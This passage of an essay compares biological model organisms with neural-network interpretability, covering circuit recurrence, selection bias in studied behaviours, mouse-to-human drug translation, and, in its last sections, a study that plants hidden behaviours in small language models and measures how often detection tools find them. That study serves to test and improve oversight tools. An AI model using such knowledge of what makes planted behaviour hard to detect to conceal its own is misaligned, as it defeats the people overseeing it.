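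To show that a network uses a different mechanism, researchers need a case in which the two mechanisms predict different results. Failing to find the old circuit is not enough. In the dispute over modular addition, a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should respond less strongly to pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The supposed Clock network behaved like a Pizza network, which was strong evidence against there being two separate algorithms.

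Transformers can solve the indirect-object task in different ways. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a version of the task that uses symbols instead of English. One with a single layer and two heads solved it perfectly. Because both heads are in the same layer, they can't pass signals from one layer to the next, as the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit do.

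By this standard, Xu's result for Pythia is inconclusive. Previous-token heads clearly matter there, but Xu did not determine what information they pass on. They might feed induction heads that signal a repeated name, as in one of the routes in GPT-2 small. Removing three induction heads had almost no effect, which seems to be evidence against this. But Xu had earlier found that at least six heads in Pythia perform induction, so the remaining ones may have compensated.

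### Parts and arrangement in networks

In several of the biological cases, evolution kept the parts of a mechanism and changed how they were connected. Xu's results on indirect objects look similar at first. All three models have heads with each of the four attention patterns, and the models differ mainly in how much they depend on each kind of head.

But the method may make the parts look more widespread than they are. Xu took the five heads in each model that looked most like name movers, which yields five candidates even if a model has no name movers. The best candidate in Pythia attended to the right name 20 times as much as to the wrong one, and the best in OLMo only about four times as much. Whether both count as the same part depends partly on the threshold chosen.

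Induction is an exception to the pattern. In transformers, both the parts and their arrangement recur. In Mamba, the arrangement seems to be the same even though the parts differ. This is closer to the case of *bicoid*, where the network lasted but the gene that starts it changed.

A more fundamental problem with the comparison is that researchers have no equivalent of a gene sequence for identifying attention heads. A geneticist can recognize a Hox gene by its sequence and then find that it does something new in another species. Researchers identify attention heads by what they attend to or what they do, so if a head took on a new function in another network, they would call it a different kind of head. It would therefore be hard for them to discover that the same heads persist across networks while their functions change.

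The number of good ways to do a task may be a better predictor of whether a circuit recurs in other networks. To continue "A B … A" with B, a network has to connect B with the token before it. A transformer has few simple ways to do that, but many ways to choose between two names, including one that needs only two heads. This would explain why induction has recurred more consistently than the indirect-object circuit, but the explanation is a guess based on a handful of tasks. Researchers could test it by training small networks on tasks with different numbers of known solutions and checking whether retrained copies use the same solution less often when more solutions exist.

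## Asking whether the studied behaviours are typical of a network

Researchers have found induction heads in nearly every transformer they have checked. That is good evidence about induction, but it doesn't show that networks do most other things in such a simple way. In a circuit case study, researchers choose a network and also one of the many things it does, and checking more networks corrects only for the choice of network.

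Imagine a grid with a column for every network and a row for every behaviour. Finding induction circuits in a hundred networks fills in a hundred squares of one row and leaves every other row blank. Suppose researchers score how easy each circuit is to understand, and want the average for the whole grid. If they draw *m* behaviours and *n* networks at random and study every combination, the variance of their estimate is

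B/m + N/n + R/(mn)

Here B is the variance between behaviours, N is the variance between networks, and R is the remaining variance. If all three equal 1, studying one behaviour in 100 networks gives a variance of 1.02. Studying ten behaviours in ten networks also takes 100 analyses, but gives a variance of 0.21. With a single behaviour, the variance never falls below B, however many networks the researchers add.

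The formula also assumes random draws. If most published circuits are compact because researchers favour compact ones, as in the earlier invented example, confirming each circuit in a hundred more networks does not correct the bias.

### Familiar genes and familiar circuits

Biologists have measured a similar bias in their choice of genes. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that 5% of them account for half of the publications. The 16% of genes that biologists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

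To see what drives this attention, the team used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes to predict how many publications each gene had. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers, and predictions from just 15 of the features were almost as good. These 15 included the length of the gene, how much RNA cells make from it and how readily its protein mixes with water. Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily a gene can be studied with traditional methods.

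Adding the number of publications on each gene's counterparts in model organisms raised the correlation to 0.87. Genes that are easy to study in flies and mice may therefore get more attention in humans, although research on human genes probably also prompts some of the work in flies and mice.

A gene's importance also partly explains how much it is studied. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as others to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait. But *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, a study of genes active mainly in the brain, found no prominent differences between the well-studied genes and the neglected ones, nearly a sixth of the total.

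Circuit researchers also return to familiar cases. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research, includes seven published analyses as replication tasks. They cover identifying indirect objects, predicting later years and modular addition, among others, and two of these three were also among Xu's four tasks. A few papers are weaker evidence than a count like Stoeger's, and a known circuit is a sensible choice for checking a method. Still, the evaluation's open-ended questions suggest what the familiar cases leave out, such as how a model detects sarcasm and why it struggles to write a specified number of words.

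### What a genome-wide screen adds

Genome-wide screens give biologists a partial remedy. In one common kind, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable nearly every gene, typically one per cell across a huge population of cells, and then see which losses change the cells. They don't have to guess in advance which genes will be interesting. If 2,000 of 18,000 genes each slow growth when disabled, they can say that about 11% of the tested genes matter for growth. A laboratory that tested only 20 promising genes and found that 15 mattered would not know the share among genes in general.

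Stoeger and colleagues found that even recent CRISPR screens had no data on about 13% of human protein-coding genes. When biologists write up a screen, they may also highlight only a few of the genes it found. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 CRISPR screens that had together found 9,268 genes whose loss changed the cells. The titles and abstracts mentioned 18 of them.

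No abstract has room for thousands of genes, so the drop in number is unsurprising. But the 9,268 genes had received about as much attention as human genes in general, while the 18 were much better studied. Richardson and colleagues found the same shift toward well-studied genes in 148 studies of gene activity. However, the full results were still in public databases, so anyone could calculate the shares.

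Circuit researchers can already use automated methods to score every attention head, or even every neuron, for its effect on a task, somewhat like a genome-wide screen in biology. But they still choose the tasks by hand.

### The same components for every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two such methods to compare the circuits for six tasks in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easier and a harder set of science questions.

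EAP-IG and RelP both start with a prompt and a slightly altered version that has a different answer. They estimate how much the model's output would change if one part of the model behaved as it does on the altered prompt. EAP-IG bases this estimate on how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part, while RelP uses a different rule to trace the output back through the network.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani kept the top-scoring 10% of parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once for whole components, meaning attention heads and MLP blocks (the groups of neurons in each layer that work on one token at a time), and again for single neurons. They then asked two things about each circuit:

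- **Consistency:** do the same parts recur from one example to the next? They measured this by reuse, the average share of an example's own list that belongs to the task's circuit. If a list has 70 components and 62 of them are in the circuit, reuse is 89%.
- **Specificity:** does the circuit matter more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do? They ablated a task's own circuit and recorded the drop in accuracy, then subtracted the average drop on that task from ablating the other five circuits. They called the difference the specificity gap.

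| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Ablating random components of the same number and type did less damage on five of the six tasks, so the circuits did matter.

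We learn little about how a network does a particular task from a circuit that would turn up for any task. An *E. coli* cell needs ribosomes, which assemble its proteins, to digest lactose, but it needs them for most other things too. A biologist who named ribosomes as the mechanism for digesting lactose would leave out parts specific to it, such as the lactose repressor.

In one of the Llama models, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Li and Subramani think these components may do general work that every task needs.

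This affects how researchers should interpret overlap between circuits. An earlier study of GPT-2 Medium found that the indirect-object task shared 78% of its attention heads with a task about coloured objects, and presented this as evidence that the model uses one algorithm for both. Li and Subramani point out that the heads might instead be necessary for many tasks. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ablate the heads and test the model on an unrelated task.

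Despite the low specificity, the six tasks may use different mechanisms, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and two tasks may depend on different ones. The neuron circuits support this reading, since ablating a task's own circuit damaged performance far more than ablating another task's. But those circuits covered only about 4% of the neurons the method picked out for any one prompt.

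There were exceptions. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged. Addition had some components of its own, and removing them reduced the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand in GPT-2 small contains no MLP blocks and may be more specific than these automated ones.

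### One task with many circuit diagrams

Researchers also need to know whether a change in the inputs creates a new behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw five words followed by a target word, then ten distractors, then the first five words again, and had to supply the target. The researchers made versions of the task with rarer or more common words, plus one that mixed them in roughly their natural proportions, and extracted 75 circuits.

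The circuits, here sets of connections between components, varied with the inputs. In the largest model, circuits for the same kind of input overlapped by 0.385 on average, compared with 0.366 for different kinds. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and someone who looked only at the diagrams might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The researchers tested that idea by starting with the connections common to all five kinds of input, then adding those that seemed specific to one kind. If the added connections were specialized, they should have helped mainly with their own kind of input. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 points on their own kind and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other kinds was 81–97% of the gain on their own.

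Connections common to the circuits for at least three of the five kinds of input recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. In the largest model, however, the connections common to all five achieved only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy.

These tests could have missed real differences, so the researchers also trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorized word after a different cue. Ablations had confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. This makes the result for copying more convincing, but it doesn't rule out differences at particular word positions or among features inside a component.

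A core that persists across inputs could still be general machinery of the kind Li and Subramani found, but there is some evidence against that in this case. Previous-token heads, which are needed for copying, were overrepresented in the core, and heads that mainly attend to the start of the text were underrepresented.

### Satisfying insight for a quarter of prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did report how often their analysis succeeded. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model's neurons, with 30 million features, and used it to draw an "attribution graph" for each prompt, showing which features influenced which others.

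The graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they had tried. They called the published cases existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

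They gave a similar share for one of their best-known findings. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for possible last words, such as "rabbit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have been planning, or the stand-in may have lacked features for the planned words. Without this figure, readers could easily have assumed that the model always plans its rhymes.

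The team chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, so its success on a quarter of them can't be taken as an estimate of how many of the model's behaviours people can understand. If the team favoured promising prompts, the share for ordinary ones would be lower, though better tools might raise it. Even the successes explained only a small part of what the model was doing. Many features in a typical graph belonged to what Lindsey and colleagues called "boring" circuits, such as those that register that a prompt is about numbers. Like the components common to Li and Subramani's six tasks, these circuits are necessary but don't explain how the model arrives at a particular answer.

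Each graph also covers only one prompt, which is a single instance of a behaviour. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, later reviewed the method and noted that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. By then people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia, but the review included no new success rate, and nobody seems to have published one since. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes mechanistic explanations as often incomplete, and complex behaviours that unfold over long outputs as hard to isolate.

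### Drawing a fair sample

To draw behaviours at random and report every result, as the imaginary team in the earlier example did, researchers need a list of them to draw from. They also have to decide beforehand what would count as success.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) includes a small example of such a draw, though it is not about circuits. The researchers had compared their own program for applying legal rules with leading language models on three tasks, picked because they suited the program. To check for bias, they drew six more at random from 153 tasks in the LegalBench collection, and fixed the selection before reading the task descriptions. On the simplest kind of task, the program's advantage shrank to between 1 and 3 percentage points. Without the three hand-picked tasks, the combined test clearly detected an advantage over only one of the language models, GPT-5.4.

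A random sample of tasks from LegalBench represents only the tasks that people chose to include in it. Circuit researchers could avoid depending on such a collection by picking 200 random places in the text a model processes and trying to explain the model's prediction at each one. If they succeeded at 50, they would estimate that they could explain 25% of the model's predictions on that text, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

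Sampling 200 of a model's predictions at random would give researchers a denominator, but common behaviours would dominate the sample and most rare ones would be missing. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 predictions has only a 2% chance of appearing among 200. The rare behaviours might be the ones people care about most, such as helping with a dangerous request. Researchers could deliberately include more text that prompts such behaviours and then give each of those cases less weight in the total. They would also have to choose between sampling from ordinary web pages and from conversations with users, which could give quite different results.

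### Why behaviours are harder to list than genes

A genome is finite, and biologists largely agree on which parts of it code for proteins, but a list of its genes still depends on what they count as a gene. Biologists who considered only protein-coding genes had no reason to look for microRNA genes such as *lin-4*.

Behaviours have no comparable boundaries. Completing a sentence with "Mary" could count as finding an indirect object, avoiding a repeated name or predicting a noun. Each description covers a different set of sentences, but the sets overlap, so researchers who counted all three as separate behaviours would count some predictions three times.

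Counting circuits also can't show whether the studied behaviours are typical. One mechanism can have many diagrams, as in the Pythia copying study, and one task can have several circuits, as the indirect-object task seems to. The later-year task may itself be several behaviours. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, researchers at Goodfire found that GPT-2 uses a mixture of rules of thumb for it, some of which apply only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11.

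Listing inputs instead of behaviours doesn't help much, because there are too many inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so even ten-token prompts have about 10⁴⁷ possibilities. Most are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the ones that aren't, and a network may do something new on a prompt that nobody has tried.

A network's parts are much easier to list than its behaviours. A team could draw 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at random and try to explain each one. This would give an estimate of how many heads people can understand, but not of how many behaviours they can understand. The team would also still have to choose which behaviours to test, because one head may contribute to many.

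## Using one case as a stand-in for a distant target

A random sample helps researchers describe a whole class. A company that tests a stroke drug on mice instead wants to know what the drug will do in one other species, humans. The mouse is a surrogate, so it has to respond to the drug as people do.

Standing in for a particular target is harder than being typical. A claim about most mammals can survive a few exceptions, but a typical mammal is no use to a drug company if humans are one of the exceptions. A stand-in can also be reliable for one outcome and not for another. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked well in both animals and patients, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry, as Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*.

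### Opposite conclusions from the same mice

By 2013, researchers had run nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and every one had failed. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) checked whether mice react to injury as people do.

The researchers measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 patients with burns, and four healthy volunteers who had received a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial toxin. For each condition, they also had data from 16 mice with a similar injury or dose and 16 untreated mice. They then selected the genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in people. Of these, 4,918 had a counterpart they had also measured in mice.

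| Comparison | R² | Genes that changed in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Human injuries and human burns | 0.91 | 97% |
| Human endotoxin and either human injury | 0.47 | 88% |
| A human condition and a mouse model | 0.09 at most | 47–63% |
| Two mouse models | 0.13 at most | 39–63% |

R² is the share of the variation in one set of changes that the other set accounts for. About half of the genes would change in the same direction by chance alone, so the mice matched the direction of change in patients little better than chance. Gene activity also recovered much faster in the mice, returning halfway to normal within hours or a few days, while in patients this took one to six months or more.

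Some of the gap may come from the experiments rather than the species. The burns covered 53% of the skin in a typical patient but only 25% in the mice, because nobody could keep mice with much larger burns alive. Mouse and human blood also contain different mixtures of white cells, and a change in the mixture alters the average gene activity even if no single cell changes. But the two species clearly differ in their sensitivity to endotoxin. The lethal dose for most strains of mice is 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram, while 30 nanograms per kilogram, less than a hundred-thousandth as much, has reportedly sent a person into shock.

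Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015) and reached the opposite conclusion. They included only genes that had changed significantly in both species. Of these, 77–93% changed in the same direction, and rank correlations between mice and humans ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

The gap between these correlations and Seok's is smaller than it looks, because Seok's are given as R², which is the square of an ordinary correlation and therefore smaller. The Hospitalist's *Mice are suitable models for inflammatory conditions, study suggests* gives both results as ordinary correlations between patients with burns and various mouse models. The correlations were 0.14 to 0.28 for the first team's genes and 0.36 to 0.59 for the second team's. Squaring the highest figure gives 0.35, so even with the more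 favourable choice of genes, the mice accounted for at most about a third of the variation in people.

The choice of genes explains most of the remaining difference. Suppose 1,000 genes change in people, but only 200 of them change clearly in mice, while the other 800 move slightly up or down at random.

| Invented figures | Genes | Same direction in both species |
|---|---|---|
| Changed in both species | 200 | 180 (90%) |
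| Changed only in people | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| All genes that changed in people | 1,000 | 580 (58%) |

Counting all 1,000 genes gives 58% agreement, while counting only the 200 that respond in both species gives 90%. Both figures are correct. The 58% reflects how much of the human response also occurs in mice, and the 90% reflects how often the shared responses go in the same direction.

The second result is evidence of similarity, since genes that changed in both species could still have changed in opposite directions. But it has limited use for extrapolation, because researchers can't tell which genes changed in both species until they have the human data. Someone who has only a mouse result needs to know how often a gene that changes in mice also changes in people. Seok and colleagues came closer to measuring this by repeating their analysis with genes chosen for their response in mice.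 The correlations for mice rose only slightly, to an R² of 0.22 at most.

To avoid choosing genes, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, used every gene in the data and checked whether groups of genes involved in inflammation had become more or less active together. They found a significant match in 96% of comparisons between human studies, 57% between human and mouse studies, and 47% between different mouse studies.

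So the mouse studies matched human ones at least as often as they matched one another, which suggests that "the mouse" is too broad a category to accept or reject. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* matched most of the human studies well, as did mice whose gut the researchers had pierced so that its contents leaked, but mice that had swallowed endotoxin didn't match them at all. Weidner and colleagues also extended Takao and Miyakawa's method to more of the data and found significant correlations in 121 of 137 comparisons. They concluded that the method overestimates agreement, and it couldn't pick out the better mouse models.

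All three analyses share two limitations. The mice were far more uniform than the patients, and *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* (2023) calls it questionable to compare a single strain with such varied people. More importantly, the analyses compared how mice and people respond to an injury, while drug developers need to know how both respond to a drug. Two species could react to burns through many different genes and still both benefit from a drug that blocks one they share. In Harvard Magazine's *Mouse model doesn't work for human inflammatory diseases*, H. Shaw Warren, a lead author of the 2013 study, considered it problematic to extrapolate from mice to complex human diseases but thought mice had been valuable for studying particular genes and mechanisms.

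### What approval rates measure

Drug trials test the response to treatment directly, so one way to judge animal research might be to count the treatments it produces. Ineichen and colleagues collected 122 reviews covering 54 diseases and 367 treatments tested in mice and other animals. Of the 281 treatments first studied in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of human study, 40% had reached a randomized trial, and 5% had been approved.

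A treatment can fail to win approval even if the animals were a good guide. The 5% figure, now a popular argument against animal testing, therefore doesn't show that animals give the wrong answer 95% of the time. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026) lists several possible reasons for such failures, including lack of money, poor commercial prospects, manufacturing problems and badly designed trials. Half of the treatments never reached people, so they have no human results to compare with the animal results. Nobody knows what approval rate to expect without animals. Ineichen and colleagues suggest looking at medical devices, which developers mostly create without animal research, because their approval rate might be just as modest.

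A review of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), gives a more detailed breakdown. About 20% of its 1,257 rodent studies led to human trials of the treatment for the same or a related purpose. The review could classify what happened to 83 of the drugs:

| Outcome | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Approved for the use tested in rodents | 3 |
| Approved for that use, with caveats | 4 |
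| Approved for a different use | 29 |
| Approved only in some regions | 5 |
| Not approved | 27 |
| Failed | 15 |

Neither the three clear successes out of 83 nor the 15 outright failures gives an error rate for rodent studies, though a critic of rodent research could cite the first number and a defender the second. Some of the drugs were approved for a different use. Statins, for example, were approved for high cholesterol, which is no evidence about whether rodent studies correctly predicted their effect on injuries in people.

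Ineichen and colleagues report the most favourable figure in the debate, 86% "concordance" between animal and human studies. This figure compares how often each kind of study was positive, not how often the two agreed. Among 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, 79% of animal studies and 62% of clinical studies had positive results. The team calculated the ratio of the two rates for each treatment and combined the ratios to get 0.86.

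Two rates can be similar even when the individual results disagree. Suppose eight of ten drugs work in animals and seven of the ten work in people. The ratio of human to animal successes is 7/8, or about 88%. But if the two drugs that failed in animals both work in people, only five drugs work in both, and the animal and human results match for just five of the ten. *Animal to human translation* (2019) reports that an earlier study, which compared results case by case, found a match for three of six treatments. Six treatments are too few to establish a general rate.

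Ineichen and colleagues think weak study design explains much of the gap between promising early results and rare approvals. In their data, 50% of randomized trials were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies, which fits their view that less rigorous studies make treatments look better than they are. Animal studies also often test treatments under different conditions from those doctors face. Researchers typically try stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and patients after about 19.4. A drug that helps only when given early would succeed in the animals and fail in the patients, even if animals and humans responded to it identically.

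Sueur is more pessimistic. He points to research in which more rigorous animal studies found smaller effects, and argues that if poor studies were the main problem, better ones should translate better to patients. But if weak studies exaggerate how well a drug works, a rigorous study should find a smaller effect, and that effect may be closer to the disappointing one in patients. To find out whether rigorous animal studies translate better, researchers would have to compare their results with human results for the same treatments.

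### Making the stand-in more like the target

One way to make the laboratory mouse a better stand-in for people is to change how it lives. Laboratory mice grow up in very clean cages, so they encounter few of the microbes that wild mice and people do. In 2016 David Masopust, Stephen Jameson and colleagues housed laboratory mice with mice from pet shops. The laboratory mice's immune cells, which had resembled those of newborn babies, came to look more like those of human adults.

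In 2019 Stephan Rosshart, Barbara Rehermann and colleagues implanted embryos of a standard laboratory strain in wild mice. The pups, which they called "wildlings", had laboratory genes but picked up microbes from their wild mothers. The researchers then tested two treatments that had looked good in ordinary laboratory mice but failed in people. One was an antibody that activates the CD28 receptor, as TGN1412 did in the disastrous trial of 2006. In laboratory mice it mainly increased the number of cells that calm the immune system, but in wildlings it caused an inflammatory reaction. The other blocks an inflammatory signal called TNF. It saved laboratory mice from a lethal dose of endotoxin but didn't save the wildlings, much as similar treatments had failed in patients with sepsis.

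These results are impressive, but both treatments were already known to have failed in people. A mouse in which every treatment failed would have passed the same two tests. Researchers would also need to show that treatments that work in people work in wildlings, and then use wildlings to predict some human results before anyone knows them.

A second approach is to make a "humanized" mouse by giving it human cells. Researchers usually start with a strain that has almost no immune system, so that it doesn't reject them, and then transplant human blood stem cells or liver cells. In 1993 an experimental hepatitis drug, fialuridine, killed five of the fifteen patients in a trial, although animal tests had not indicated a risk of severe liver damage. In 2014 Gary Peltz and colleagues reported that the drug caused liver failure in mice with largely human livers, but not in mice without them.

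Human tissue makes a mouse a better surrogate for questions about that tissue, but the rest of the animal is still a mouse, with an impaired immune system. A mouse with a human liver might reveal that a drug is toxic to the liver but be useless for finding out whether the drug triggers an immune reaction.

US regulators have meanwhile begun to rely less on animals. In 2022 Congress removed the requirement to test drugs on animals before trying them in people. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to phase out many animal tests, starting with those for antibody drugs, and said it wanted animal safety studies to become the exception within three to five years. That month NIH announced an office to develop and validate non-animal methods, and in July it said it would stop issuing funding calls exclusively for animal research. In December the FDA proposed letting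 makers of certain antibodies shorten or skip long toxicity tests in monkeys.

The main substitutes for animal tests are computer models and human cells, including cells grown as miniature organs or on chips that imitate an organ. Human cells remove the difference between species but introduce a difference between a dish and a body, which can matter just as much, as TGN1412 shows. In standard tests, human blood cells in a dish barely reacted to the antibody. After the trial, researchers found that the cells reacted strongly when the antibody was fixed to a surface instead of dissolved.

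### When researchers cause the illness themselves

Many human diseases don't occur naturally in mice, so researchers have to induce them. The induced disease may differ from the human one, which would make the mouse a poor surrogate even if mice and people responded to every disease in the same way.

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerves that control the muscles. For decades researchers have mostly studied it in mice that carry a mutated human gene called *SOD1*. These mice become paralysed and die early, much like people with ALS. But *SOD1* mutations cause only about 2% of human cases. Many treatments that helped the mice failed in patients, most of whom had ALS from other causes.

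The mice have been a better guide for patients who share their mutation. Tofersen, a drug that makes cells produce less of the SOD1 protein, prolonged the lives of rodents with the mutated gene. The FDA approved it in 2023 for patients with *SOD1* mutations because it lowered a marker of nerve damage, although the main trial hadn't shown a clear improvement in symptoms after six months. This suggests that an induced disease should share the human disease's cause, not just its symptoms.

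Researchers can sometimes avoid inducing the disease by choosing another species. Sueur notes that pet dogs develop tumours spontaneously, which laboratory rodents seldom do, and that vets can run proper trials on the dogs. A new treatment may help the dogs as well as provide evidence about people.

### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

AI safety researchers have a similar difficulty with planted-behaviour models. They want tools that can find hidden, unwanted behaviour in a network, such as deception. To test a tool, they train a network to have a particular behaviour, so they know what the tool should find, and then check whether it does. They hope the result will also hold for networks that acquire such behaviour in ordinary training.

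Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished language model further on a small amount of material about it. Several tools have found behaviours planted this way quite easily. But this training may leave unusually obvious traces inside the network. If so, the tools would do worse on behaviour that developed in other ways.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 models with planted behaviours from two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion parameters. The behaviours were harmless: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, and mentioning submarines whenever the military came up.

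They planted each behaviour in seven ways. Three basic methods trained a finished model further, using different material:

- example conversations in which a model shows the behaviour;
- invented documents, such as news articles, that mention it indirectly;
- pairs of answers, with training to prefer the one that shows it.

The team used each method both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, which makes six. For the seventh, they went back to an earlier version of OLMo and repeated a stage of its original training. That stage also uses pairs of answers, and the team first altered some of them to fit the behaviour. This "integrated" method is closer to how a model might pick up a behaviour by accident, because the relevant examples are scattered among everything else the model is learning.

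A model that shows a behaviour more often might be easier to detect for that reason alone. The team therefore adjusted the training until all versions with the same behaviour showed it about equally often when given a suitable prompt. On the final test, nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The team also checked that the models rarely showed the behaviour without such a prompt, and excluded from the main results some submarine models whose ordinary answers revealed it.

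Finally, they made 96 more models by distilling the behaviours into students that lacked them. They paired teachers built on OLMo with students built on Gemma, and vice versa, to prevent the hidden transfer that *Subliminal Learning* had found between models with the same base.

One of the four tools they tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's internal activity. A second language model, given no description of the planted behaviour, tried to work it out from the oracle's answers. The prompts were unrelated to cakes, food or the military.

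| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from finished models trained further on pairs of answers | 6.0% |
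| Distillation from integrated teachers | 4.8% |

The same tool could therefore look fairly good or nearly useless, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Results from the other three tools also varied widely. The integrated versions were usually among the hardest to interpret, though one tool did comparatively well on the integrated model that favoured Italian food.

The results supported few other general rules. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing in unrelated text made the planted behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and about the same in four, whereas earlier research had found that it reliably hides such behaviour. The ranking of the training methods changed from one behaviour to another, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Even switching the source of the training examples changed the results for the submarine models.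 Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the variation between methods probably isn't just noise, although the team tested this only on the models with false beliefs about cakes.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that models trained on the usual material are easy to interpret because some of that material is written in an unnatural style. A student model learns only from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it wouldn't pick up that style. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

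All the versions of a behaviour had roughly the same symptoms, yet the tools gave very different results on them. This is good evidence against treating any single planted-behaviour model as a stand-in for networks that misbehave on their own, but weaker evidence about which kind would be a good stand-in. The integrated and distilled models are harder to interpret, but that alone doesn't make them realistic. Nobody has shown that a network that became deceptive in ordinary training would resemble them more than the easy ones. The experiment also used small models with harmless habits, and results might differ for larger models with more complicated behaviours.

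Another problem is that the tools worked best when researchers could use them to compare the altered model with the original. A researcher who has planted a behaviour always has the original, but when a commercial model acquires a behaviour during its main training, there may be no version that differs only in lacking that behaviour.

### Natural cases, knockouts and pathology models

Using "model organism" for a network with a planted behaviour hides most of these problems, because the term suggests something that researchers found and not something they made. In 2026 an AI safety researcher proposed dividing the networks that now share the name into three groups:

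| Proposed name | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model organism | Networks from training of the kind that companies really use | Google's Gemma models |
| Knockout | Networks whose training someone changed to see what would follow | A model trained only on text from before 1930 |
| Pathology model (or trait model) | Networks that someone trained to show a chosen behaviour | A model with a planted deception |

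A geneticist makes a knockout by disabling a gene, then looks at what changes. If a brown mouse's pups come out white, the gene probably helps to make pigment. Someone who builds a pathology model starts with the symptom and looks for a way to produce it. In neural networks, a knockout can therefore give good evidence about what a stage of training does, while a pathology model mainly provides an example of the behaviour to study. The proposal also recommends a separate class for models designed as worst cases, which are not meant to be typical.

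The names would help readers see what kind of inference a paper is making, but the groups overlap. Szablewski and colleagues' integrated models resemble the first group because they went through a nearly normal training stage, but their planted behaviour puts them in the third. A normal commercial model can also have a deliberately induced behaviour. Chinese developers, for example, train theirs to avoid certain political topics.

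Such models could help to test whether results on models with planted behaviours carry over to commercial ones. Outsiders can establish what a Chinese model avoids by asking it questions, so they can check a tool's findings against a known behaviour that no interpretability researcher planted. If a tool finds planted behaviours but misses this one, its success on the planted models is a poor guide to how it will do on commercial ones. A tool that finds it has still been tested only on behaviour that the developers intended, and safety researchers are often more worried about unintended behaviour.

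## Adding species and networks to correct the sample

A commercial model that avoids political topics adds something that models with planted behaviours lack. Biologists also have to ask what each new species would add to their sample. They can fund only a few, so the choice depends on what they want to find out.

### Pristionchus, a close relative of the worm

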